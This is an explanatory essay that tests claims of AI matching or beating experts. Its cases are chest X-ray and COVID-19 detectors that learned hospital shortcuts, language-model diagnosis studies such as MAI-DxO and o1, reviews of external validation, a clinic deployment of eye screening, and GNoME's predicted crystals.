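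Oakden-Rayner also asked what the pneumonia label meant. HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now* explains that it could refer to signs on the X-ray or to an illness in the patient. A patient with a weak immune system can have pneumonia and a clear X-ray, and an X-ray can show signs of pneumonia in a patient who doesn't have it. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that a radiologist who sees a shadow on the lung and knows that the patient has a fever and a cough would appropriately call it pneumonia, while one who sees only the image might choose a vaguer word. Because the label comes from the radiologist's report, it may depend on information that isn't in the image.

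This criticism applies more strongly to some of CheXNet's results than to others. The paper also claims that CheXNet beat earlier programs on all 14 diseases. That comparison used the extracted labels as the reference standard, so their errors directly affect the scores. For the comparison with radiologists, the four readers labelled the 420 images afresh, so wrong training labels would, if anything, have put CheXNet at a disadvantage. But fresh labels don't resolve the ambiguity, because four people looking at a single X-ray can't establish whether the patient was ill.

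The same group soon ran a better study with a successor program, CheXNeXt. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared it with nine radiologists, three of them still in training. Three other specialists in chest imaging set the reference standard by majority vote, so the radiologists being tested no longer helped decide the right answers. For pneumonia, CheXNeXt had an AUC of 0.851 and the radiologists 0.823. The interval for the difference ran from −0.087 to 0.125, so either could be clearly better. Across the 14 conditions, CheXNeXt was significantly better on one, significantly worse on three and not significantly different on ten. It read 420 images in 1.5 minutes, while the radiologists took four hours on average.

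The group had changed the program, the measure and the readers along with the reference standard, so the 2018 result can't be used to determine which change removed the advantage. It also doesn't show that radiologists are better at detecting pneumonia. The claim that CheXNet outperformed radiologists in general never had adequate support, and the group itself later claimed performance "comparable to practicing radiologists". The first claim has still lasted. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, a systematic review from 2026, counts the CheXNet paper among six "high-quality investigations".

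### What the reviews found

Three large reviews examined whether such weaknesses were common. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, 2019) covered 82 studies of programs that detect disease in medical images. Only 14 tested the program and the clinicians on the same cases, drawn from outside the source of the training data. In those 14, pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for the programs and 86.4% for the clinicians, and specificity was 92.5% and 90.5%. These results are close to a tie, and they may favor the programs because the review used the most accurate result from each study.

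The BMJ review by Nagendran and colleagues, which found many abstracts claiming equal or better performance, also examined how the 81 studies were done. Only nine were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the test before collecting cases, and six took place in a real clinical setting. The median comparison group had four experts, so at least half of the studies had no more readers than CheXNet's and therefore had wide margins of error. The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 studies as having a high risk of bias.

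Comparator groups may have grown since then. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of cancer research, reports an average of 12 clinicians per model, but the number ranged from 1 to 109.

In breast screening studies, how well AI performed depended heavily on what it was compared with. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, BMJ, 2021) reviewed 12 studies with 131,822 women. In five small studies, radiologists read a set of test images in a laboratory, and all five AI systems were more accurate than a single radiologist. Three much larger studies, with 79,910 women, compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made during actual screening. In these studies, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist,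 and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

The larger studies were also biased, in this case toward the radiologists. Women whom the radiologists had cleared usually had no biopsy, so a cancer that only the AI flagged counted as a false alarm unless it was found during follow-up. Still, outperforming one reader in a laboratory study was poor evidence that these systems could replace a screening program's readers. These were also early systems, and the MASAI trial in Sweden has since tested a newer approach on women attending screening.

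American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, during the 1990s and 2000s. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, recounts that the promising early studies did not lead to clinical benefit and that the software may have harmed patients.

### MAI-DxO and doctors without their usual resources

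By 2025 the boldest medical claims were about general language models that reason about written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presented Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) and described its performance as superhuman. In this system, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests.

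The team turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an interactive test. The test-taker starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers, and another grades the final diagnosis. MAI-DxO's most accurate version was right in 85.5% of cases. A cheaper version was right in about 80%, at an average cost of roughly $2,400 per case for tests and visits.

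The system was compared with 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, who had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They produced 764 diagnoses on the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had kept aside until the system was finished. The doctors were right 19.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2,963, and the best of them reached 41%. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this wide with 21 doctors, and the system scored higher than both the average doctor and the best one.

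A more serious concern is that the doctors could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues banned these mainly because the cases are on the internet, so a search could have turned up the answer, and because some search engines now add AI-written summaries. They also wanted to measure what doctors know on their own, without help from the kind of AI under test.

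Those are good reasons to block the journal's website and chatbots, but they don't justify a total ban. The team could have supplied textbooks and treatment guidelines that did not contain the cases. Losing reference works probably also handicaps doctors more than it does a language model, which has already learned from a vast amount of medical text. Nori and colleagues accept that doctors normally use such tools, consult colleagues and refer hard cases to specialists, and they call their human figures a first approximation.

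They also ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The journal publishes each case with a final diagnosis, so doctors had already solved all of them, but with the help of specialists and laboratories, and in more than the 12 minutes that the study's doctors spent on average. The experiment supports the claim that MAI-DxO beats generalists working alone from memory on hard teaching cases, but it didn't test whether the system beats doctors in their normal working conditions.

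The choice of cases also limits the claim. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the team could not measure false alarms. A system that is too quick to suspect rare diseases would do well in this test but raise false alarms in an ordinary clinic.

### From "superhuman performance" to "performance"

Another group, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), gave some of its comparison doctors their usual tools. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, they tested OpenAI's language models o1-preview and o1 and reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The latest version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Science on 30 April 2026. There, the group dropped "superhuman" from the title and abstract and wrote that the model outperformed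 doctors.

The table shows the main comparisons from the Science version. The scores are not comparable between rows, because each experiment had its own scale.

| Experiment | Comparator | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning on 20 teaching cases, share of perfect scores | Senior doctors from an earlier study | 98% | 35% |
| Treatment decisions in 5 cases | Doctors from an earlier study, with usual reference tools | 89% | 34% |
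| Diagnosis of 6 unpublished cases | Doctors from an earlier study, with usual reference tools | 97% | 74% |
| 76 emergency patients, on arrival | Two doctors | 67% | 55% and 50% |
| The same patients, on admission to a ward | The same two doctors | 82% | 79% and 70% |

The differences in the third and fifth rows are not statistically significant. The model was also not significantly better than doctors at listing diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. The 2024 version included the non-significant results for the six unpublished cases and the dangerous diagnoses, so its data did not support its claim of superhuman performance in every experiment. In the Science version, Brodeur and colleagues list both results among the study's limitations.

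In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects in detail to the most quoted gap, 89% to 34%. The scoring mostly adds points for each checklist item and deducts none for unnecessary tests. One question offers 19 points across 22 items, and asking whether the patient can afford food earns as much as ordering an abdominal scan. A model that writes at length will collect more of these points than a doctor who lists only the next few steps. In a separate experiment on the journal's cases, a plan of more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, still scored "helpful" for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder.

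The objection is plausible, though nobody has rescored the answers with a penalty for excess. allenlimd also points out that most of the doctors' results came from earlier publications with different graders, which could explain part of a gap if one set of graders was stricter. But allenlimd is wrong to say that the earlier doctors judged different cases. Brodeur and colleagues reused the earlier studies' cases for the treatment decisions and the six unpublished cases.

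Neither problem affects the emergency experiment much. The model and two senior doctors worked from the same hospital records, and each could list up to five diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whose they were, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The same two graders had earlier decided each patient's true diagnosis from the full medical record. These controls make this the best-designed comparison in the paper. Adam Rodman, one of the paper's senior authors, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world".

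The experiment still had only two doctors, who scored 55.3% and 50.0% at arrival. Applied to those scores, the formula used for the four radiologists gives an interval of about 19% to 86% for doctors in general, which is nearly useless and includes the model's 67%. The result therefore shows only that o1 beat these two doctors on these patients. Both doctors were also specialists in internal medicine, working from text about people they had never met, and their disadvantage shrank as the records filled up.

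Outside experts disagreed more about what the study meant than about its quality. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release's claim of better "emergency room decisions", because the model's task was to suggest diagnoses as a second opinion and nobody treated a patient on its advice. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield wanted to know which patients the model got wrong, since its errors might be concentrated among older people or those who don't speak English.

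Xing also noticed that doctors using AI scored lower than the AI alone. On the treatment cases, doctors using GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 41%, while GPT-4 alone scored 42% and doctors without it scored 34%. On the six unpublished cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92% and doctors using it scored 76%. A comparison group of doctors with AI can therefore be weaker than the AI alone, at least on these scoring schemes, and a program's success in a test doesn't mean that doctors will do equally well when they use it.

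Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and ask for trials with patients. They expect newer models to do at least as well as o1, which OpenAI had already replaced when the paper came out. But they tested only text, and they cite studies in which general models reason less well about images and other non-text information. So their results are not evidence that a general model can match a radiologist at reading an X-ray.

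## Whether results hold at new sites: medical imaging models

Even when many doctors take part, a reader study tests a program only on images from particular hospitals. Other hospitals have different scanners and patients, and their radiologists may describe the same shadow in different words. A program that beats doctors at one hospital may do worse than doctors at another, so a claim about radiologists in general needs external validation, which means testing the program on images from other hospitals.

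CheXNet's developers had not tested it at a new site when they claimed that it beat radiologists. All the chest X-rays used to train and test it came from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2018 Zech and colleagues rebuilt the model and tested versions of it on X-rays from three hospital systems.

### Pneumonia models at three hospital systems

The team had 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, another on Mount Sinai images and a third on both. They set aside a fifth of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for internal tests, and used the Indiana images only for external tests.

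| Training images | Internal AUC | Outside site | External AUC | Significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | Yes |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | No |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | No |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | Yes |

All five external results are lower than the internal ones, three of them significantly. The other two come from Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, so the confidence intervals are wide (0.644 to 0.807 for the NIH model). Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed real drops there.

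The pooled model, trained on both hospitals, had the best internal result and the largest drop. For each test, the team chose a cut-off that would catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening program might. At those cut-offs, the pooled model's specificity, the share of images without pneumonia that it correctly cleared, was 70.6% in the internal test and 23.0% in Indiana. It would have flagged 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia images, along with about 2,900 of the 3,768 others.

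The separate results for the pooled model's home hospitals suggest that it performed about as well in Indiana as it had at home. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, compared with 0.815 in Indiana. Both home figures are far below 0.931 and close to the single-hospital models' results, so the 0.931 is the figure that needs explaining.

### Ranking X-rays by hospital alone

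The explanation is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore tend to rank images with pneumonia above those without it.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |
| Share from Mount Sinai | 91.5% | 20.1% |

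To find the rule's AUC, take random pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. The rule ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other comes from the NIH, which happens in 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% of pairs. If both images come from the same hospital, the rule can't separate them, and the pair counts as half right. Such ties make up 25.2% of pairs and add 12.6 points, which brings the AUC to 0.857. For any rule that only sorts cases into a high group and a low group, there is a shorter way to get the same answer:

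AUC = (share of positives in the high group + share of negatives in the low group) / 2 = (0.915 + 0.799) / 2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test images, which had a slightly different mix of cases, and got 0.861. That is higher than the internal result of either single-hospital model, even though the rule uses no information from the X-rays.

The pooled model's AUC was 0.931 overall, but only 0.805 at one hospital and 0.733 at the other. By the same arithmetic, it must have correctly ranked at least 97% of the pairs made up of a Mount Sinai pneumonia image and a clear NIH image. It could have done that just by recognising the hospital.

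The team trained another network to identify which hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average image had about 36 regions that were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

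A model that a hospital builds only for its own use can have the same problem. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. The team learned why the task was so easy only when they looked through the images. The two units had scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

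### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

A network can recognise the hospital, but the pneumonia model may not have used that information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital, keeping the overall rate at 5%. In the table, the AUCs for hospital alone come from applying the formula above to each group, and the other AUCs are the team's results.

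| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, and the model did equally well on internal data and on data from Indiana. As the rates moved apart, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut, because the groups were otherwise alike. The internal rise is better established than the Indiana fall, because the confidence interval for the lowest Indiana AUC (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the Indiana interval for equal rates.

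Someone who saw only the experiment's internal results would have picked the model with an AUC of 0.899 over the one with 0.739, but the model they picked would have been the one that did worst in Indiana.

Differences in labels and patients may explain some of the drops between the real hospitals. Mount Sinai's images were labeled positive whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was done less often at the other two hospitals. Most of its X-rays also came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

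The study leaves no reason to assume that CheXNet would beat radiologists at other hospitals until it is tested against them there. It doesn't refute the claim that CheXNet beat radiologists on NIH images, because no radiologists took part in the study.

### COVID-19 detectors built from two collections

Some early COVID-19 datasets had an extreme version of the same problem. Few X-rays of people with COVID-19 were available early in 2020, so several research groups took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. An image's source therefore always revealed whether it was positive or negative. By the formula above, a rule based only on the source would have an AUC of (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, a perfect score.

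In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) of the University of Washington rebuilt such detectors to see what they had learned. The 408 positive images came from a public collection assembled from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the negatives came from ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection used to train CheXNet. The models had an average AUC of 0.992 in the internal test but 0.76 on X-rays from Spain.

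They describe this as losing half of the predictive performance. That is right if performance is measured from 0.5, the score for guessing, because the lead over guessing shrank from 0.492 to 0.26. A news story from the university's Allen School (2021) described accuracy as "reduced by half", which is a different and more dramatic claim.

The team expected better results from the Spanish images because the positives and negatives came from the same region and the same researchers had published both. Models trained on them did just as well on Spanish images, with an AUC of 0.995, but the AUC fell to 0.70 on the American and web images. The Spanish negatives all came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times, and apparently those differences were enough for the models to tell the two groups apart.

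The team looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. Some maps highlighted the lungs, and others highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn for publication, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The team then tested these clues directly. In one example, moving the side marker from a positive image to a negative one raised the model's estimate that the patient had COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. The opposite swap mattered less, as the positive image still scored about 99% with the negative image's marker.

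DeGrave and colleagues also found evidence against two other explanations for the performance gap. Simpler models, which might have been less able to memorise quirks of the training data, had the same gap. The gap also remained when the positive test images were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so it is unlikely to have come from infected patients with normal-looking lungs.

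The evidence is weaker for their broadest conclusion, that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease. Half the models' lead over guessing disappeared on images from outside sources. Some of the remainder may come from shortcuts, because networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from both sources, but nobody measured how much those clues contributed. The team also trained another kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positives. That network changed the lungs as well as the markers, so networks can learn genuine signs too.

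External validation won't reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model could learn to spot the tube and do well on stored images from any hospital. But in an emergency department it would miss patients who hadn't had the tube put in yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

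The study tested reconstructions of detectors, not the original trained models. Research groups usually publish only instructions for building a model, DeGrave told Physics World for *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The team built hundreds of variants and found that the network's design made little difference, while the data made a large one. This is good evidence against a way of collecting data, but somewhat weaker evidence against any one published program. As for harm to patients, DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it beyond research.

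### What a review of the COVID-19 models found

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, reviewed the research on COVID-19 models for X-rays and CT scans published between January and October 2020. They found 415 relevant papers, but only 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. They judged that none of the 61 had produced a model of potential clinical use. In the final version, published in Nature Machine Intelligence, they covered 62 studies and reached the same conclusion.

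Reported accuracies reached 99% on X-rays, and AUCs reached 1.00 on CT scans. But 47 of the 61 papers reported only an internal test. Another 13 claimed external validation, but one of those used a collection that included its training images, a case of data leakage. Roberts and colleagues rated 54 papers as having a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the risk in the other seven as unclear.

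Many papers relied on public collections that anyone could contribute to, so nobody could be sure that the patients labelled positive had COVID-19. Some papers compared people who had COVID-19 with children who didn't, so a model could do very well by telling adults from children.

Most of these claims were therefore unsupported rather than refuted, and nobody knows how the models would have performed at a new hospital. But one COVID-19 model did perform about as well on data from new sites. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later images from the health system that supplied the training data, and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside collections. With the same cut-off used throughout, sensitivity was 51% on the health system's images and 45% to 52% on the outside collections, so the model missed about half of the infected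 patients in each dataset.

These modest scores may be close to the best possible with X-rays, since COVID-19 doesn't always show in the lungs. On images from outside its own collection, this model did only slightly better than the detectors DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, which scored 0.76, though the test images were different. The gap was much larger on internal tests, where those shortcut-prone detectors scored 0.99 and this model scored 0.82.

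Later work supports the idea that the training images made the difference. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each test whether one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates positive from negative images. Both properties did so in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. These appear to be the same three collections on which the 2022 model held up. Finding no shortcut in these tests does not rule out shortcuts based on other properties.

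### How often performance drops elsewhere

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) provides the fullest comparison of internal and external results for published algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that the review covered 86 algorithms from 83 studies, and that more than 80% did worse on external images, including 24% that did substantially worse. "Substantially" seems to mean a loss of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, the definition that *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives when it cites a review with nearly the same result. The pooled pneumonia model, which fell from 0.931 to 0.815, would meet that definition.

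So some loss is normal, and a large loss happens about a quarter of the time. These rates cover only programs whose makers tested them at other sites and published the results, and other programs may do worse. Yu and colleagues warn of publication bias. They also advise caution about programs that did better on outside images than on their original ones, because the outside images may have leaked into training or may not represent real patients. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, quotes one such case, in which the outside set of breast ultrasounds contained "very straightforward examples".

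External validation is still uncommon in some fields. In *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy*, a review of programs for a common skin cancer, one of 15 studies had an external test. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* reported external validation in 18.8% of studies. The externally validated brain tumour programs had slightly, but not significantly, better scores, and the reviewers suggest that groups with strong methods may be more willing to test them elsewhere.

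*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six studies from January 2022 to June 2025 that reported both internal and external tests. Performance was lower on the external tests in all six. That is too few studies to give a better rate than the earlier review or to show whether the problem has become more or less common since then.

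Better network designs do not appear to have solved the loss of accuracy at new sites. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on several designs, some much newer than CheXNet's, each trained on one of four public chest X-ray collections and tested on the others. The best AUCs on images from the training collection ranged from 0.848 to 0.944, and AUCs on the other collections could be 0.2 to 0.3 lower. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a drop of 0.3 removes most of a model's advantage over chance.

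All of these studies concern programs trained for a particular kind of image. They provide little evidence about the general models of 2026, which are trained on far more varied data. The developers of those models often don't disclose enough about the data for outsiders to know whether a test is external.

### Drops without a shortcut

A program can also lose accuracy at a new hospital because the patients there are harder to diagnose. Suppose that a program detects 95% of severe pneumonias and 60% of mild ones at any hospital. At a hospital where 80 of 100 cases are severe, it detects 76 severe and 12 mild cases, a sensitivity of 88%. At a clinic where 20 of 100 are severe, it detects 19 severe and 48 mild cases, a sensitivity of 67%. The program uses no shortcut and works the same way in both places, but someone comparing the two figures might conclude that it had stopped working properly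 at the clinic.

Something similar may have happened in one of the studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, where specificity fell from 94% to 70% among older trauma patients. Older people have more old injuries and worn joints, which a program might mistake for fresh damage. Such a drop still matters to a hospital with many older patients. Training the program on more images of older patients might help, but removing side markers would not.

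Some performance measures also depend on how common the disease is. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of about 82% when a third of patients are ill, but about 8% when 1% are. Its AUC stays the same as long as the ill and healthy patients are otherwise similar. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* also reports losses of up to 0.411 in a precision-based measure. Different disease rates in the four collections may explain some of those losses, but they can't explain the drops in AUC in the same way.

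A different mix of patients can also raise a program's score. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of programs for a cancer of the eye, found external results mostly as good as internal ones. One program scored 0.864 on internal data and 0.931 at the Mayo Clinic, and the reviewers think the two groups of patients may have differed in how often suspicious spots turned into cancer. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review of several types of data, the accuracy of a program that analyzes brain scans rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in India, while the AUC of one that analyzes voices fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

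A claim of superhuman performance compares a program with people, so checking it at a new hospital requires the doctors' scores there as well as the program's. Suppose that radiologists detect 85% of the severe pneumonias and 50% of the mild ones in the example above. Their sensitivity is then 78% at the hospital and 57% at the clinic, so the program leads by 10 points at both sites, even though its own sensitivity fell by 21 points. If the program had instead relied on side markers, its accuracy would have fallen at the new site while the radiologists' stayed the same. Distinguishing these cases requires testing doctors at the new site, which neither Zech and colleagues nor DeGrave and colleagues did. Their results undermine the internal scores on which a claim of superiority might rest, but don't show whether the program or the doctors would do better at the new hospital.

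### Google's eye-screening program in Thai clinics

A program can also have problems at a new site before it gives any diagnosis. Google's program for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, had done well on stored photographs. Its developers said its accuracy was above 90%, comparable to a specialist's. It seemed well suited to Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists elsewhere. An answer could take up to 10 weeks, while the program could in principle give one within minutes.

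Beede and colleagues, most of them at Google, interviewed staff and watched eye screening at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The program was designed to reject photographs too poor to grade reliably, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, so pictures often came out blurred or too dark. Nurses sometimes thought a rejected picture was readable. A patient whose picture the program rejected had to see a specialist at another site, even if the eye was healthy, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because clinics had to upload each picture before the program could grade it.

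An accuracy figure that leaves out rejected photographs can mislead, even though rejecting a bad photograph is safer than guessing and is not an error in the usual sense. If the program had been correct on 90% of the pictures it accepted, it would have correctly assessed 0.79 × 0.90, or about 71%, of all the pictures nurses submitted. A fair comparison with specialists would count how many of the rejected pictures the specialists could read.

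Beede and colleagues studied how the clinics used the program and did not measure whether its grades were right. Their findings therefore neither support nor weaken the claim that it is as accurate as specialists on good photographs. They do show that tests on stored images poorly predict how a screening service will run, because someone has usually removed the unusable pictures and nobody is waiting for the result. A trial in working clinics, like the MASAI trial of breast screening, measures results with those difficulties present.

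## Whether predictions are new: GNoME's crystals

Researchers can test an X-ray program at another hospital because they can find out what illness the patients had. Most of the crystals that Google DeepMind announced in November 2023 existed only as computer predictions. Researchers need to know whether these crystals could form, and whether they would be new, before comparing the list with the work of human chemists.

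### How GNoME produced its list

GNoME stands for graph networks for materials exploration. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which a fast program picks candidates and a slow calculation checks them.

The team began with crystals from two public databases, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), and made new candidates by swapping elements. In an ordinary swap, one element replaces another throughout the crystal. The team also allowed partial swaps, in which the new element replaces the old one in only some positions. The swaps produced more than a billion candidates. Separately, the team started from chemical formulas alone and generated 100 random arrangements of atoms for each formula that looked promising.

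A graph neural network then estimated each candidate's energy. It treats the crystal as a network of atoms, linking those less than 4 ångströms (0.4 billionths of a metre) apart. Each atom starts with numbers that identify its element. The program updates these numbers in several steps, using those of the atom's neighbours, and then uses the result to calculate the energy of the whole crystal. The first version was trained on about 69,000 materials.

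The team checked candidates with a low enough predicted energy using density functional theory (DFT), a standard method of approximating the quantum mechanics of a crystal's electrons. DFT is much slower than the network but more reliable, and it also calculates where the atoms would settle. The team added the DFT results to the training data and used newly found stable crystals as starting points for further swaps. After six rounds, the network's average error had fallen from 21 to 11 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. DFT confirmed more than 80% of the swapped crystals that the network predicted would be stable, up from less than 6% at the start. For the formula route, the rate rose from less than 3% to 33%.

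### What "stable" means

A crystal counts as stable here if no mixture of other substances with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose that metals A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −200 meV per atom, counting the pure metals as zero. Someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead separate into one unit of AB (two atoms) and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of

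(2 × −200 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −100 meV per atom

If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −120, it is 20 meV below that mixture and counts as stable. At −80, it would be 20 meV above the mixture and predicted to decompose. On a graph of energy against composition, lines connecting the stable substances form a boundary called the convex hull, and all other substances lie above it.

A crystal can also lose its place on the hull when someone finds another crystal. If A₂B is later found with an energy of −180, then A₃B could separate into one unit of A₂B and one atom of A, with an average energy of (3 × −180) / 4 = −135. That is lower than A₃B's unchanged energy of −120, so A₃B is no longer stable.

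Merchant and colleagues found 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with earlier databases, but only 381,000 remained on the hull once the new structures were also compared with one another. So about 1.8 million of the "2.2 million new crystals" that Merchant and Cubuk announced are unstable by GNoME's own final calculation. Some could still exist, since known compounds can lie slightly above the hull.

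### The claim and the evidence for it

The new entries and the older ones that stayed on the hull made a total of 421,000 stable crystals. Merchant and colleagues call this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". The previous total, by their recalculation, was 48,000, so the increase is a factor of 8.8. Elsewhere they call it "almost" an order of magnitude and, in the conclusion, "more than" one. The phrase "known to humanity" matters more than the rounding, because both totals count crystals calculated to be stable, and only about 20,000 of the 48,000 had come from experiments.

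The best evidence that GNoME finds real crystals comes from chemists who weren't using it. The team had worked from copies of the databases made in 2021, so they could compare GNoME's predictions with crystals other people had made since. They found 736 experimental structures that matched. This is close to a blind test, and a method that didn't work would be very unlikely to produce that many matches. But the matches don't give a success rate, because they amount to about one in 500 of the stable entries and nobody had tried to make most of the others. Chemists also tend to try compounds that resemble known ones, which are probably the easiest to predict.

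As a further check, the team compared GNoME's database with the 3,182 compositions the Materials Project had added since 2021. The database contained 2,202 of them, 91% with a matching structure. That coverage is impressive, but the Materials Project includes calculated crystals that nobody has made, so the match is partly between two sets of calculations. The team also recalculated some energies with a more accurate version of DFT. About 84% of the new two- and three-element crystals remained stable, as did 87% of the four-element crystals they tested.

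These recalculations address errors in the energies but not the effects of heat, because all the energies describe crystals at absolute zero. Merchant and colleagues list this limitation among the open problems in their conclusion, along with whether anyone can make the crystals.

### Credible, novel and useful

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published the best-known critique a few months later, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They propose that a predicted material should be credible, meaning that someone could make it, and novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of known compounds, and that there should be some evidence that it is useful. They looked through 250 entries in a public selection from GNoME, then analysed the full list of stable structures, which by then had 384,870 entries.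 They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three criteria.

Their simplest objection concerns usefulness. The list has 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which are also highly radioactive. The two groups make up about 11% of the list. Without them, it would still have some 343,000 entries, seven times the earlier total.

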